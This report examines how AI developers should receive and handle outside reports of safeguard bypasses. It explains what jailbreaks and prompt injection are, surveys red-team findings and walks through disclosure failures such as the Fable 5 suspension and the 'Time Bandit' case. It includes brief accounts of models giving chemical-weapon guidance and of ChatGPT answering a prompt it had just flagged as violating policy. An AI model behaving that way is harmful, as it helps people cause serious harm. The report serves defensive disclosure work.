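# What an organisation needs before it invites outside reports of AI safeguard failures

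## What is a safeguard bypass, and what does it mean to invite reports of one?

A safeguard bypass is any input or procedure that makes an AI system produce something its safeguards should have stopped. Companies that build generative AI (systems that produce text, code or pictures on request) have policies that forbid some uses, such as getting help with weapons or with breaking into other people's computers. Safeguards are the measures meant to make the system follow those policies. Outsiders keep finding ways around them. Some would rather tell the company about a bypass than exploit it or post it online, and a few companies have begun to invite such reports.

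A company that invites reports has to read them, store them securely, check whether they are true and get the fault fixed. In September 2025, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on computer security, and AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, told developers to have mature arrangements for this work before inviting reports, as Rowe reported in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*.

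### Safeguards, jailbreaks and prompt injection

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) defines safeguards as technical interventions that stop users from getting harmful information or actions from an AI system. Most safeguards work in one of two ways. The developer, which is the organisation that trains the model, can teach it to refuse certain requests. Or the developer can add a classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks any it flags as harmful. Some developers also try to detect and ban malicious users.

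An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A bank buys access to a model and builds a chatbot on it, which makes the bank the deployer. The bank restricts the chatbot to banking topics. The chatbot refuses when a customer asks for a poem, but writes a limerick when another customer asks for a mortgage statement in rhyme. The second customer has used a jailbreak, which is a bypass that a user causes by the way they prompt the model. This jailbreak is narrow because it only produces verse. If a fixed opening paragraph made the chatbot produce anything the bank had ruled out, including horoscopes and football predictions, that paragraph would be a universal jailbreak.

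Prompt injection comes from a third party. Suppose the chatbot can read web pages, and someone has hidden an instruction on one of them to end every answer with the word "marmalade". A customer asks for a summary of the page and gets one that ends with "marmalade". The customer did nothing wrong, and would be the victim if the instruction were more harmful.

A narrow jailbreak can still be serious. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions an alleged jailbreak, confined to hacking, that led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

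### How long a bypass takes to find

AISI employs red-teamers, people who attack a system, with its maker's permission, to find its weaknesses. By December 2025 they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The forbidden answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

In some areas, though, jailbreaks took much more effort than before. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, attacking both with requests about biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, to jailbreak the second. But these were two different systems, which AISI did not name, and biological misuse is among the areas that developers defend best. Part of the 40-fold gap also arose because the 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the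 7-hour one required the expert to invent something new. Outside biology, AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily, and some very recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available ones.

Safeguards also don't seem to improve automatically as models become more capable. AISI found almost no relation between general ability and resistance to attack across the models in a public attack competition, with ability accounting for about a tenth of the variation. AISI attributed the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort the developer had put into them.

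In spring 2026 AISI's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtained hacking advice from it in about six hours, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. That is close to the seven hours in the earlier test, but that test covered biology rather than hacking, so the two numbers don't show a trend. Hours of expert labour may also not stay a useful measure for long, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

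*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred. As of the end of July, FAR.AI had jailbroken Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood everything it tried, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Within a week, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, cited a universal jailbreak that someone else had used to get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The $14,000 estimate was a lower bound only for the attacks FAR.AI had tried.

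The main reason to ask outsiders is that any single attempt to bypass a safeguard will probably fail, and a developer's own staff can make only so many attempts and tend to think alike. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, which produced a little over 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. The AI Security Institute (AISI) already does some of this work from outside, and its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses. But AISI is a government body that the developers know and have chosen to work with, whereas an organisation that invites reports from anyone has to deal with strangers.

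### One report, from receipt to publication

Inviting reports of safeguard bypasses is modelled on practice in software security. A vulnerability disclosure programme is a published channel, with rules, through which outsiders can report security faults, usually without payment. The NCSC runs one for its own websites, with an online form and no monetary reward. A bug bounty programme also pays for valid reports. The NCSC and AISI call the equivalents for bypasses a Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programme and a Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programme. In this report, "bypass programme" means either one.

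Such invitations are uncommon. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, as of August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and between them they ran both open programmes and ones that vet their members.

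Most such programmes in software follow some form of coordinated disclosure. The reporter, who finds the fault, tells the maker first and keeps it from the public for an agreed period, called the embargo, so that the maker has time to fix it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes a thirty-year history of the practice. Regulators and international standards now call for it. Embargoes customarily lasted a few months.

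Suppose a student discovers the opening paragraph that gets the bank's chatbot to talk about anything, and sends it to the developer of the underlying model. The developer gives the report a number and stores it where few people can open it, along with the prompt, the answers, the date and, as far as the student can tell, the version of the model. The developer then acknowledges the report and says when the student will hear more, because a reporter who hears nothing has little reason to keep the bypass secret.

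Staff then try to reproduce the bypass by running the paragraph many times against the same version of the model. If it works in six of twenty runs, they record that rate as the finding. If they tried it only once, they could get a refusal and close a valid report.

Then they grade its severity on a stated scale, according to how much harm the bypass makes possible. A prompt that gets a bank's chatbot to recite horoscopes rates low because it only embarrasses the bank. If the same prompt also gets the model past its refusals about nerve agents, the bypass rates high, and the model's developer has to act whatever the bank does. Security teams use the word triage for deciding which reports are valid, how serious they are and who must deal with them.

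First judgements at this stage can be badly wrong. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers at first thought the weaknesses were unexploitable and "useless" because of other defences. The researchers then combined the weaknesses with a known method of hijacking AI agents and took over another user's agent in about half of their attempts.

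OpenAI had fixes in place within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Those weaknesses were partly conventional software faults. AISI also found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, according to the same summary. The fixes for these included changes to the product, policy enforcement and classifier training.

A fix needs a retest, ideally by the person who found the bypass. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the universal jailbreak that AISI found in GPT-5.5 in 2026 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI later updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. The update may have worked, but nobody outside OpenAI could confirm it.

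The last step is publication. Once the embargo ends, the student can describe the discovery, perhaps leaving out the paragraph that bypassed the safeguard. Some programmes forbid publication in their contracts.

### Why a bypass is not an ordinary bug

A software vulnerability usually comes from an error in the code. An engineer can correct the error and show that the attack no longer works. Cattell and colleagues point out that a model has no clear line between its exploited and unexploited states, because it gives probable answers and everyone expects some of them to be wrong. In their example of a spam filter, a report that one unwanted email got through is nearly useless, and a thousand such reports might lead only to a routine update of the training data. A report of an easy, repeatable way to get any email past the filter is very useful. Some outputs are so bad that even one matters,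 and no formula can determine in advance whether a given report matters.

A safeguard bypass also has no faulty line of code to correct. Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, changing its architecture and redefining its purpose as possible remedies, all of them slower and less certain than a patch. Sources disagree about how much slower. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and gives this as a reason for not running a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right about different bypasses. AISI notes that a developer cannot patch an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because the developer no longer hosts it.

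When the developer hosts the model, users often cannot see which version they are using, and they cannot reproduce the old behaviour once the developer has changed the system. If a bypass stops working, the person reporting it cannot easily prove that it ever worked.

A report of a safeguard bypass may be dangerous to hold. Conventional bug reports often include a working attack, so security teams are used to handling sensitive files, but the attack generally becomes less useful as organisations patch their systems. If a jailbreak has produced usable instructions for a chemical weapon, the instructions remain usable after the developer fixes the safeguard. Both the developer and the reporter, who may be a student with an ordinary laptop, have to guard the text indefinitely or destroy it.

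A jailbreak devised for one company's model may also work on a rival's, even though the two share no code. If a developer fixes its own model and tells nobody, other companies' models may remain vulnerable. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, discusses AISI's GPT-5.5 result and classes universal jailbreaks as problems of coordination between vendors. It urges programmes to decide how they will take in AI findings before the volume of reports forces a decision.

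Severity also depends on where the model is used. The marmalade instruction is harmless in a chatbot that can only talk, but in an assistant that can send email or move money, the same weakness might let a stranger do either. The developer who receives the report may have thousands of deployers and no idea what most of them have connected to the model, so a severity grade it assigns alone is partly a guess.

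### "Flaw" or "vulnerability"?

Some of this trouble comes from the word "vulnerability". Most of the software industry relies on the definition from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE), a public catalogue of security faults managed by the MITRE Corporation. That definition requires a weakness that someone can exploit, with a negative effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. This means that someone can read or alter something they shouldn't, or stop the component from working. A model that explains how to make a poison arguably doesn't meet this definition, because the harm falls on other people and the component is unaffected.

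Cattell and colleagues therefore propose the word "flaw" for unexpected behaviour by a model that lies outside the intent and scope of its design. Intent means the purposes and uses that the makers state, and scope means the limits within which the model should operate, including what it should not do. The definition covers jailbreaks that the CVE wording might miss, as well as biased decisions that involve no attacker. Applying it means comparing what the model did with what the developer wrote down, rather than looking for damage to the component.

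So the developer has to write down the model's scope. The proposal calls for an extended model card (a standard document that describes a model and its intended uses), a procedure for widening the scope when people commonly use the model in unplanned ways, an automated check to help reproduce reports, and an independent panel to settle disputes. The panel is needed because a reporter can present an ordinary mistake as a scandal, and a vendor can reject a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders can't check.

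The proposal has two weak points. A vague statement of intent would let the developer call almost anything in or out of scope. "Unexpected" is also a poor word for jailbreaks, because AISI has found one in every system it tested, and a developer could credibly say it expected this. For a bypass programme, it seems enough to ask whether the system produced something that the developer's policy forbids and its safeguards should have stopped. The programme should keep the proposal's requirement for a written standard dated earlier than the report.

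### What the NCSC and AISI advised

The two agencies' post, *From bugs to bypasses*, appeared on 2 September 2025. Kate S, the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, and Robert Kirk, a research scientist at AISI, wrote it to find out how far the methods of computer security carry over to AI safeguards. The fullest press account is Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Rowe adds that Kate S and Kirk started from the NCSC's existing Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit and AISI's experience of testing safeguards and helping to judge a public competition in attacking AI agents.

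The agencies broadly supported bounty programmes like those OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched. They thought these could help keep safeguards effective after release, encourage a habit of responsible disclosure and give researchers practice. They set out several principles. A programme should have a clearly defined scope, so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should carry out its own review and deal with the weaknesses it finds before launch; otherwise it will spend the first months paying for reports of weaknesses it could have found itself. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation.

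The post also warned that sorting and managing reports could bring significant overheads, and the agencies did not claim that having a programme makes a model any safer. Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University whom Rowe quotes, thinks disclosure alone is not enough and that the hard part is getting defences to keep pace.

Infosecurity Magazine lists the questions that the agencies left for further research:

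- whether other areas of computer security have tools or approaches worth borrowing
- what incentives participants need
- how developers should mitigate the weaknesses that people report
- how companies might work together on attacks that carry over from one model or programme to another
- how to judge severity, especially without knowing where the model is in use
- how public and open a programme should be.

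That is a long list for a practice the agencies were recommending. It covers payment, repair, grading and admission, which make up most of what someone running a programme decides in an ordinary week.

In Rowe's account, developers must have robust and mature approaches to security management and responsible disclosure before inviting reports of bypasses, because otherwise they might not handle the reports properly. A company with no published reporting address may still hear of bypasses by accident, but one that invites reports will receive more. Some will include working instructions for serious harm, and every reporter will know the date on which the company learned of the bypass they reported.

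## What has gone wrong when such reports were mishandled?

Reports of bypasses have ended badly for different reasons. Around the end of 2024, a researcher trying to report a way round ChatGPT's safeguards could not find anyone at OpenAI to tell. In October 2025 another wrote to xAI, which makes the Grok models, and says he got only an automated reply. In June 2026 Amazon told Anthropic about a finding on Claude Fable 5. The finding also reached the White House, and by the next night Anthropic had withdrawn its two newest models under a government order. Whether anyone mishandled that report is still in dispute. Reporting flaws in ordinary software has a longer history of trouble. For example, one researcher fell out with Microsoft and spent much of 2026 publishing working attacks on its products.

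### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for everyone else, and its safeguards had to block hacking abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, company staff, the US government, AISI and private testers attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. They found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at the launch that narrow ones would probably turn up.

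Within days, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way to get security work out of it that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told the company, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

Accounts differ on how the finding got to the government. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that it happened almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else on Thursday 11 June. The officials suggested that he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report,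 and that at least five other companies called that evening and the next morning. A source in *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (Sultan, Nellis and Bensinger, 2026) also described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It imposed export controls that required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national could use either model. This applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and they were offline by about 10 p.m.

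#### What did officials ask for, and when?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side in a post on X the next day. In his account, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and he declined. Sacks wrote that the government acted "reluctantly" and was surprised that Anthropic would not cooperate with a reasonable safety request (quoted in Reece, 2026). He presented the account as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is at least partly second-hand.

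An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the effort lasted nearly 24 hours, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. But someone on Anthropic's side told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, cited a national security threat without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A source told Herrera and Nolan that there had been no earlier warning.

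The sources on both sides are unnamed and had reasons to present their own side as the patient one, but the later fix helps somewhat in judging the demand. Anthropic fixed the bypass by training a new classifier, and the government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them. If Anthropic really had only 90 minutes, it could not have made such a fix, and the only demand it could have met was to withdraw the model. If talks had been going on since Thursday evening, Anthropic could at least have paused access while it investigated. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the whole affair, and complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic.

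#### How serious was the bypass?

Officials and Anthropic were partly arguing about different things. Officials were concerned about the capabilities the safeguards might be blocking. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, and the administration reasoned that if American researchers could bypass the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not worry the government in the same way because none had reached Mythos's level.

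Anthropic looked at what the researchers had obtained. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also tested eight models on the exploit, and all of them could produce it, including Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. On this evidence, the bypass would have given an attacker nothing that other models didn't already offer.

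The company ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. The tests also don't fully address the officials' worry, because a technique that produced only routine results in one report might produce worse ones if someone more determined used it. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. No public evidence contradicts that, but the officials who disagreed have not published their reasons in any detail.

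The most useful outside opinion comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, created Microsoft's first bug bounty and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic showed her the paper and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says that the researchers used code with flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. In her view, they had not bypassed a safeguard but had got the model to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, which defenders need it to do every day. She thought that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

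Moussouris and Anthropic agree that the result was harmless but disagree about whether it was a bypass. Anthropic says it deliberately set its classifiers to refuse many probably innocent requests as a safety margin, and that the technique got an answer to a request within that margin. That still counts as a bypass, though it belongs near the bottom of any sensible severity scale. Moussouris's objection is better read as a complaint about where Anthropic set the threshold for refusal.

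Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop, they argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so. Moussouris says that her colleagues had not yet read the paper when they signed, and that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had. So the letter is decent evidence about what other models can do, but very little evidence about this technique.

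#### What remains unconfirmed

Several parts of the story rest on one unnamed source, or on none that anyone can check:

- Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Financial Express notes that it remains unclear whether Amazon was testing on its own initiative.
- The published accounts give neither the hour at which Amazon's report reached Anthropic nor what Anthropic replied.
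- Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had got access. In Tom's Hardware's summary the suspicion concerned access to Mythos, while in Financial Express' summary the group may have used Amazon's jailbreak. Anthropic says that officials never raised Chinese access when they discussed the bypass.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) also found ways past the safeguards, according to a WIRED report that AInauten summarises. How it did so, and what it obtained, is not known.

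It is also unclear how much earlier disputes mattered. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. After officials had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, Anthropic added about 50 more, and the Washington Post reported that this damaged trust. According to the same report, which Herrera and Nolan cite, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Sacks denied that earlier disputes played any part. Senator Mark Warner, who favours tighter rules on AI, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives.

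#### The return, and what had been missing

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. The press reported that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible with current methods. The government settled for much less. On 26 June it let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is reporting CAISI's view of the old safeguards accurately, the original order is harder to justify.

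Amazon knew whom to tell at Anthropic and told them, and the report was not simply ignored. But Anthropic, Amazon and the government seem not to have agreed beforehand how bad a bypass has to be before a model is taken down, or who decides. Anthropic conceded that neither developers nor governments had an agreed standard for when to act. It then took three steps that would have been more useful if they had been in place on 8 June. It began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, opened a public programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and promised a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night.

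### The report to xAI, October 2025

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, found a universal jailbreak and reported it to xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI). Unlike Amazon, which had contacts at Anthropic and access to the Treasury Secretary, he had only an email address. xAI excludes problems with its models' behaviour from its bug bounty and tells people to send them to a separate safety address, so he wrote there. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction.

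Barton-Cooper received only an automated response, according to his article with Gleave. The article appeared in August 2026, some ten months after the report, and mentions no later reply from xAI. This is one side's account, from a man arguing for a new reporting system, and it doesn't show what happened inside the company. Someone at xAI may have read the message and fixed the fault without replying, or the message may have sat unread. Barton-Cooper had no way to find out, which is a failure in either case.

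Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company may deliberately leave a report unacknowledged to limit its legal risk. Legal scholars have warned that developers may avoid documenting their models' risks because such records could later help someone sue them for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no evidence that xAI reasoned this way, and an overworked or badly organised safety team would explain its failure to respond equally well.

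xAI needed to send a proper acknowledgement, because an automated reply doesn't show that anyone has read the report. The reporter had followed xAI's own instructions, so he hadn't used the wrong channel. Even Gleave, whose organisation tests models for several developers, says that reaching the right team at a company has often meant writing to people he already knew, which a stranger with a serious finding can't do.

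### "Time Bandit", January 2025

Dave Kuszmar had the opposite problem, because he couldn't find a reporting channel he was willing to use. He had discovered a bypass, which became known as "Time Bandit", that got ChatGPT to give detailed instructions on subjects its safeguards normally block. According to an article from the security news site BleepingComputer, reposted by Digitpatrox, he tried to contact OpenAI but couldn't reach anyone. He was referred to Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties for others and handled OpenAI's security reports, but he thought the bypass and what it could reveal were too sensitive to share with a third party.

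Bugcrowd might not have been much use to Kuszmar anyway. When OpenAI opened its bounty there in 2023, it offered up to $20,000 for security flaws but nothing for jailbreaks, according to The Verge's *OpenAI offers bug bounty for ChatGPT*. Kuszmar then tried the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other government bodies, and says none of them helped. He told BleepingComputer that for weeks he felt as if something were physically crushing him.

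The report finally reached OpenAI through the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken reports of software flaws since 1988 and arranges fixes with the makers. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) records that OpenAI received notice on 16 December 2024. CERT/CC published the note, VU#733789, 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. CISA sponsors these notes, so Kuszmar had apparently asked for help from the agency that funds the service without anyone there referring him to it.

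CERT/CC staff also tested the claim and reproduced the bypass several times in a row. In these tests, ChatGPT removed their prompt, told them that it broke the usage policies, and then answered it anyway. BleepingComputer's journalists got the bypass to work too, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. Others have therefore confirmed the fault, but Kuszmar's difficulty in reaching OpenAI is known only from his own account.

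The note says that OpenAI had mitigated the problem and quotes a spokesperson thanking those who disclosed it. It does not give the date of the repair or describe a test afterwards, and a separate field still lists OpenAI's status as unknown. The note therefore doesn't show how quickly OpenAI acted once it had the report.

OpenAI lacked a clear route for sending this kind of report to its own staff that was secure enough for dangerous text. CERT/CC coordinated the report instead. It did the same in April 2025 for bypasses that affected several companies' products, publishing *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). But a reporter has to have heard of CERT/CC, and an outside coordinator adds a step when speed matters most.

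### Microsoft and Nightmare Eclipse, 2026

A reporter who gives up on private disclosure altogether can do far more damage, and for that the best example comes from software. In April 2026 someone using the name Nightmare Eclipse began publishing unpatched vulnerabilities in Microsoft products, each with working attack code. There were three in April and three more in May. Attackers used all three of the April ones in real intrusions, according to The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases ‘never justifiable’ as researcher threatens to drop more*. (A zero-day is a flaw that becomes public, or that attackers use, before the maker has a fix.)

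The researcher claimed to be retaliating. In signed blog posts, Nightmare Eclipse accused Microsoft of deleting the researcher's account for reporting flaws, withholding bounty payments and removing credit from at least one advisory. According to The Record, nobody has verified these complaints. The order of events is also uncertain. Privacy Guides' *Microsoft Patches Some Vulnerabilities from Nightmare Eclipse, Others Left Unpatched* (2026) places the loss of the account after the publications, which would make it a consequence of the dispute rather than a cause.

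In late May Microsoft replied in *A shared responsibility* (2026) that nobody had shared the details with it before release. It said such releases were never justifiable and that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and those who enable them. Microsoft did not directly threaten the researcher, and it promised to accept reports from anyone, whatever their history with the company. Many security professionals still took the statement as a threat. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Faces Backlash Over Criminal Probe Threat Against Security Researcher*, Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, called it "a new low", though he did not support the researcher's conduct either. Moussouris argued that publishing a flaw without warning is bad but keeping quiet about it is far worse, and that threats from vendors drive researchers to keep quiet.

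The releases continued after Microsoft's update of 9 June, which fixed several of the flaws and left others open. By 13 August the researcher had published a tenth, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns*. In September the researcher released exploits for products from CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Avast, according to *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits* (Arghire, 2026). *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that later that month the researcher was revealed to be Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of Microsoft Germany, and released another exploit for Microsoft's security software.

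Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the first six releases as a reminder of what happens when vendors make legal threats or break promises. The case is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. Microsoft's warning about criminal cases came after all six releases, so it can't have caused them, and the broken promises are unverified. Some people will publish whatever a vendor does, and a former employee may have grievances that have nothing to do with bug reports. The September releases also hit three companies outside the original quarrel.

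The Record lists three other complaints about Microsoft that are less dramatic but more useful to anyone designing a programme. In 2023 the chief executive of the security company Tenable said that Microsoft had left a flaw in its Azure cloud service unpatched for months after a report. In 2024 Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which handles vulnerability reports, complained that Microsoft had fixed a flaw without acknowledging that the initiative had reported it. Haifei Li, a researcher at Check Point, said that Microsoft had patched a bug he had reported without telling him. None of these reporters published attacks in response, but each had less reason to be patient with Microsoft the next time.

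A vendor needs a written record of what it has promised each reporter, and someone outside the bounty team who can hear complaints about payment or credit. If Microsoft and Naceri had an agreement, a record of it would show who broke it. In AI, only milder signs of the same trouble have appeared, such as experienced testers who say they won't join a programme because of its NDA.

The table shows where each kind of failure has a documented case. In the leak example, an insider passed on reports held by a bug bounty platform.

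| Failure | Documented for | Case, and how good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| No receipt | AI | xAI in 2025 and OpenAI around the end of 2024, both on the reporter's word |
| Wrong dismissal | AI | OpenAI's engineers at first thought weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent unexploitable, in 2025 |
| Slow repair | Software only | The Azure flaw, on the word of Tenable's chief executive |
| Leak | Software only | The insider at a bug bounty platform |
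| Disproportionate response | AI and software, disputed in both | Export controls on Fable 5; Microsoft's talk of criminal cases |
| Alienated reporter | Software only | Nightmare Eclipse, whose releases are certain and whose grievances are unverified |

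## What security management must exist before the first report arrives?

xAI had published an address for reports about its models' behaviour, and the researcher who used it got only an automated reply. An address is the cheapest part of a reporting system. Behind it, a company needs a person who can act on a report, and records of what it was running when the reporter found the bypass. It also needs somewhere safe to keep the report, which may contain text that would help someone build a weapon.

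The nearest thing to an official checklist is the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary document with 13 principles. In the code, "shall" marks a requirement for compliance and "should" marks a recommendation. A "Developer" is anyone who creates or adapts a model, and a "System Operator" is anyone who runs one in their own systems, such as the bank with the chatbot. The government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* works through the provisions for four imaginary organisations, from a company with a chatbot to a small team that gives its model away. Together, the two documents cover most of what a bypass programme needs, although the government wrote neither for that purpose.

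### Someone who can switch the model off

Every model needs a named owner with the authority to change it or take it offline. Without one, even a valid and serious report can go unaddressed. Suppose the student's universal jailbreak reaches the bank on a Saturday. An analyst confirms that it works, but the engineer who could tighten the filter wants the product manager's approval. The product manager is worried about the effect on Monday's customers, and nobody knows whether the product manager is allowed to refuse. The dispute over Fable 5 was a larger version of this problem, because Anthropic, Amazon and the government had not settled who decides when to take a model offline.

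The owner needs some options short of withdrawal. The guide suggests a fallback that turns off a chatbot's automated answers while staff repair it, and backups so that staff can return to an earlier version known to be good. Restoring a backup works well if someone has tampered with the model, but it may do little against a jailbreak, since the earlier version often has the same weakness. According to the guide, restoring a good state won't always be possible, and the developer may have to train a new model. The bank can switch off its chatbot but can't retrain the developer's model, so the chatbot's owner at the bank needs a named person to call at the developer.

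The owner also decides when to leave a bypass unfixed. In guidance on ordinary software, reported by The Stack, the NCSC accepts that not fixing a flaw can be rational, for example when the flaw is hard to reach and the organisation is about to retire the system. But it calls this "a senior-level risk decision", particularly when the reason is a shortage of staff time. The same rule makes sense for bypasses, because otherwise an analyst can make the decision by closing a ticket.

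### Records of what was running

A chatbot that the public knows by one name combines a particular version of a model, a system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user types anything), and usually filters on inputs and outputs. Different teams may change any of these without telling each other.

An inventory that lists all of them, with the date of each change, prevents the common mistake of closing a valid report because the system has changed since the report was sent. The student's paragraph worked on Tuesday, but on Wednesday another team tightened a filter for unrelated reasons. On Thursday the analyst tries the paragraph, gets refusals and closes the report as invalid. The weakness is still in the model, and somebody may loosen the filter next month because customers complain about it. With a dated record, the analyst can rebuild Tuesday's configuration,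 or at least see that something changed between the report and the test.

Staff need logs to replay what the reporter saw. If a chatbot looks things up before it answers, its answer depends on what it found, so the guide suggests recording the search terms and document identifiers, and keeping snapshots of smaller reference collections. Investigating reports of prompt injection depends heavily on these records, because the hidden instruction is in a web page or an email, and its author may have removed it by the time anyone looks.

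Staff also need logs of past conversations to find out whether anyone used a bypass before the reporter found it. The owner should check this early, because a bypass known only to the reporter calls for a different response from one that criminals have been using for months.

The code places the duty to log on System Operators, but a report about a model will often go to the developer. If deployers hold the conversations, the developer has to ask them to search, and its contracts have to allow for that. Logging also creates a privacy risk, because it builds a huge archive of people's conversations. The guide therefore recommends encrypting chat logs, and the code requires operators to tell users how they store data and whether employees may read it. Every company has to decide when to delete conversations, and its logs will not show any use of the bypass in conversations it has already deleted.

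### Ordinary security first

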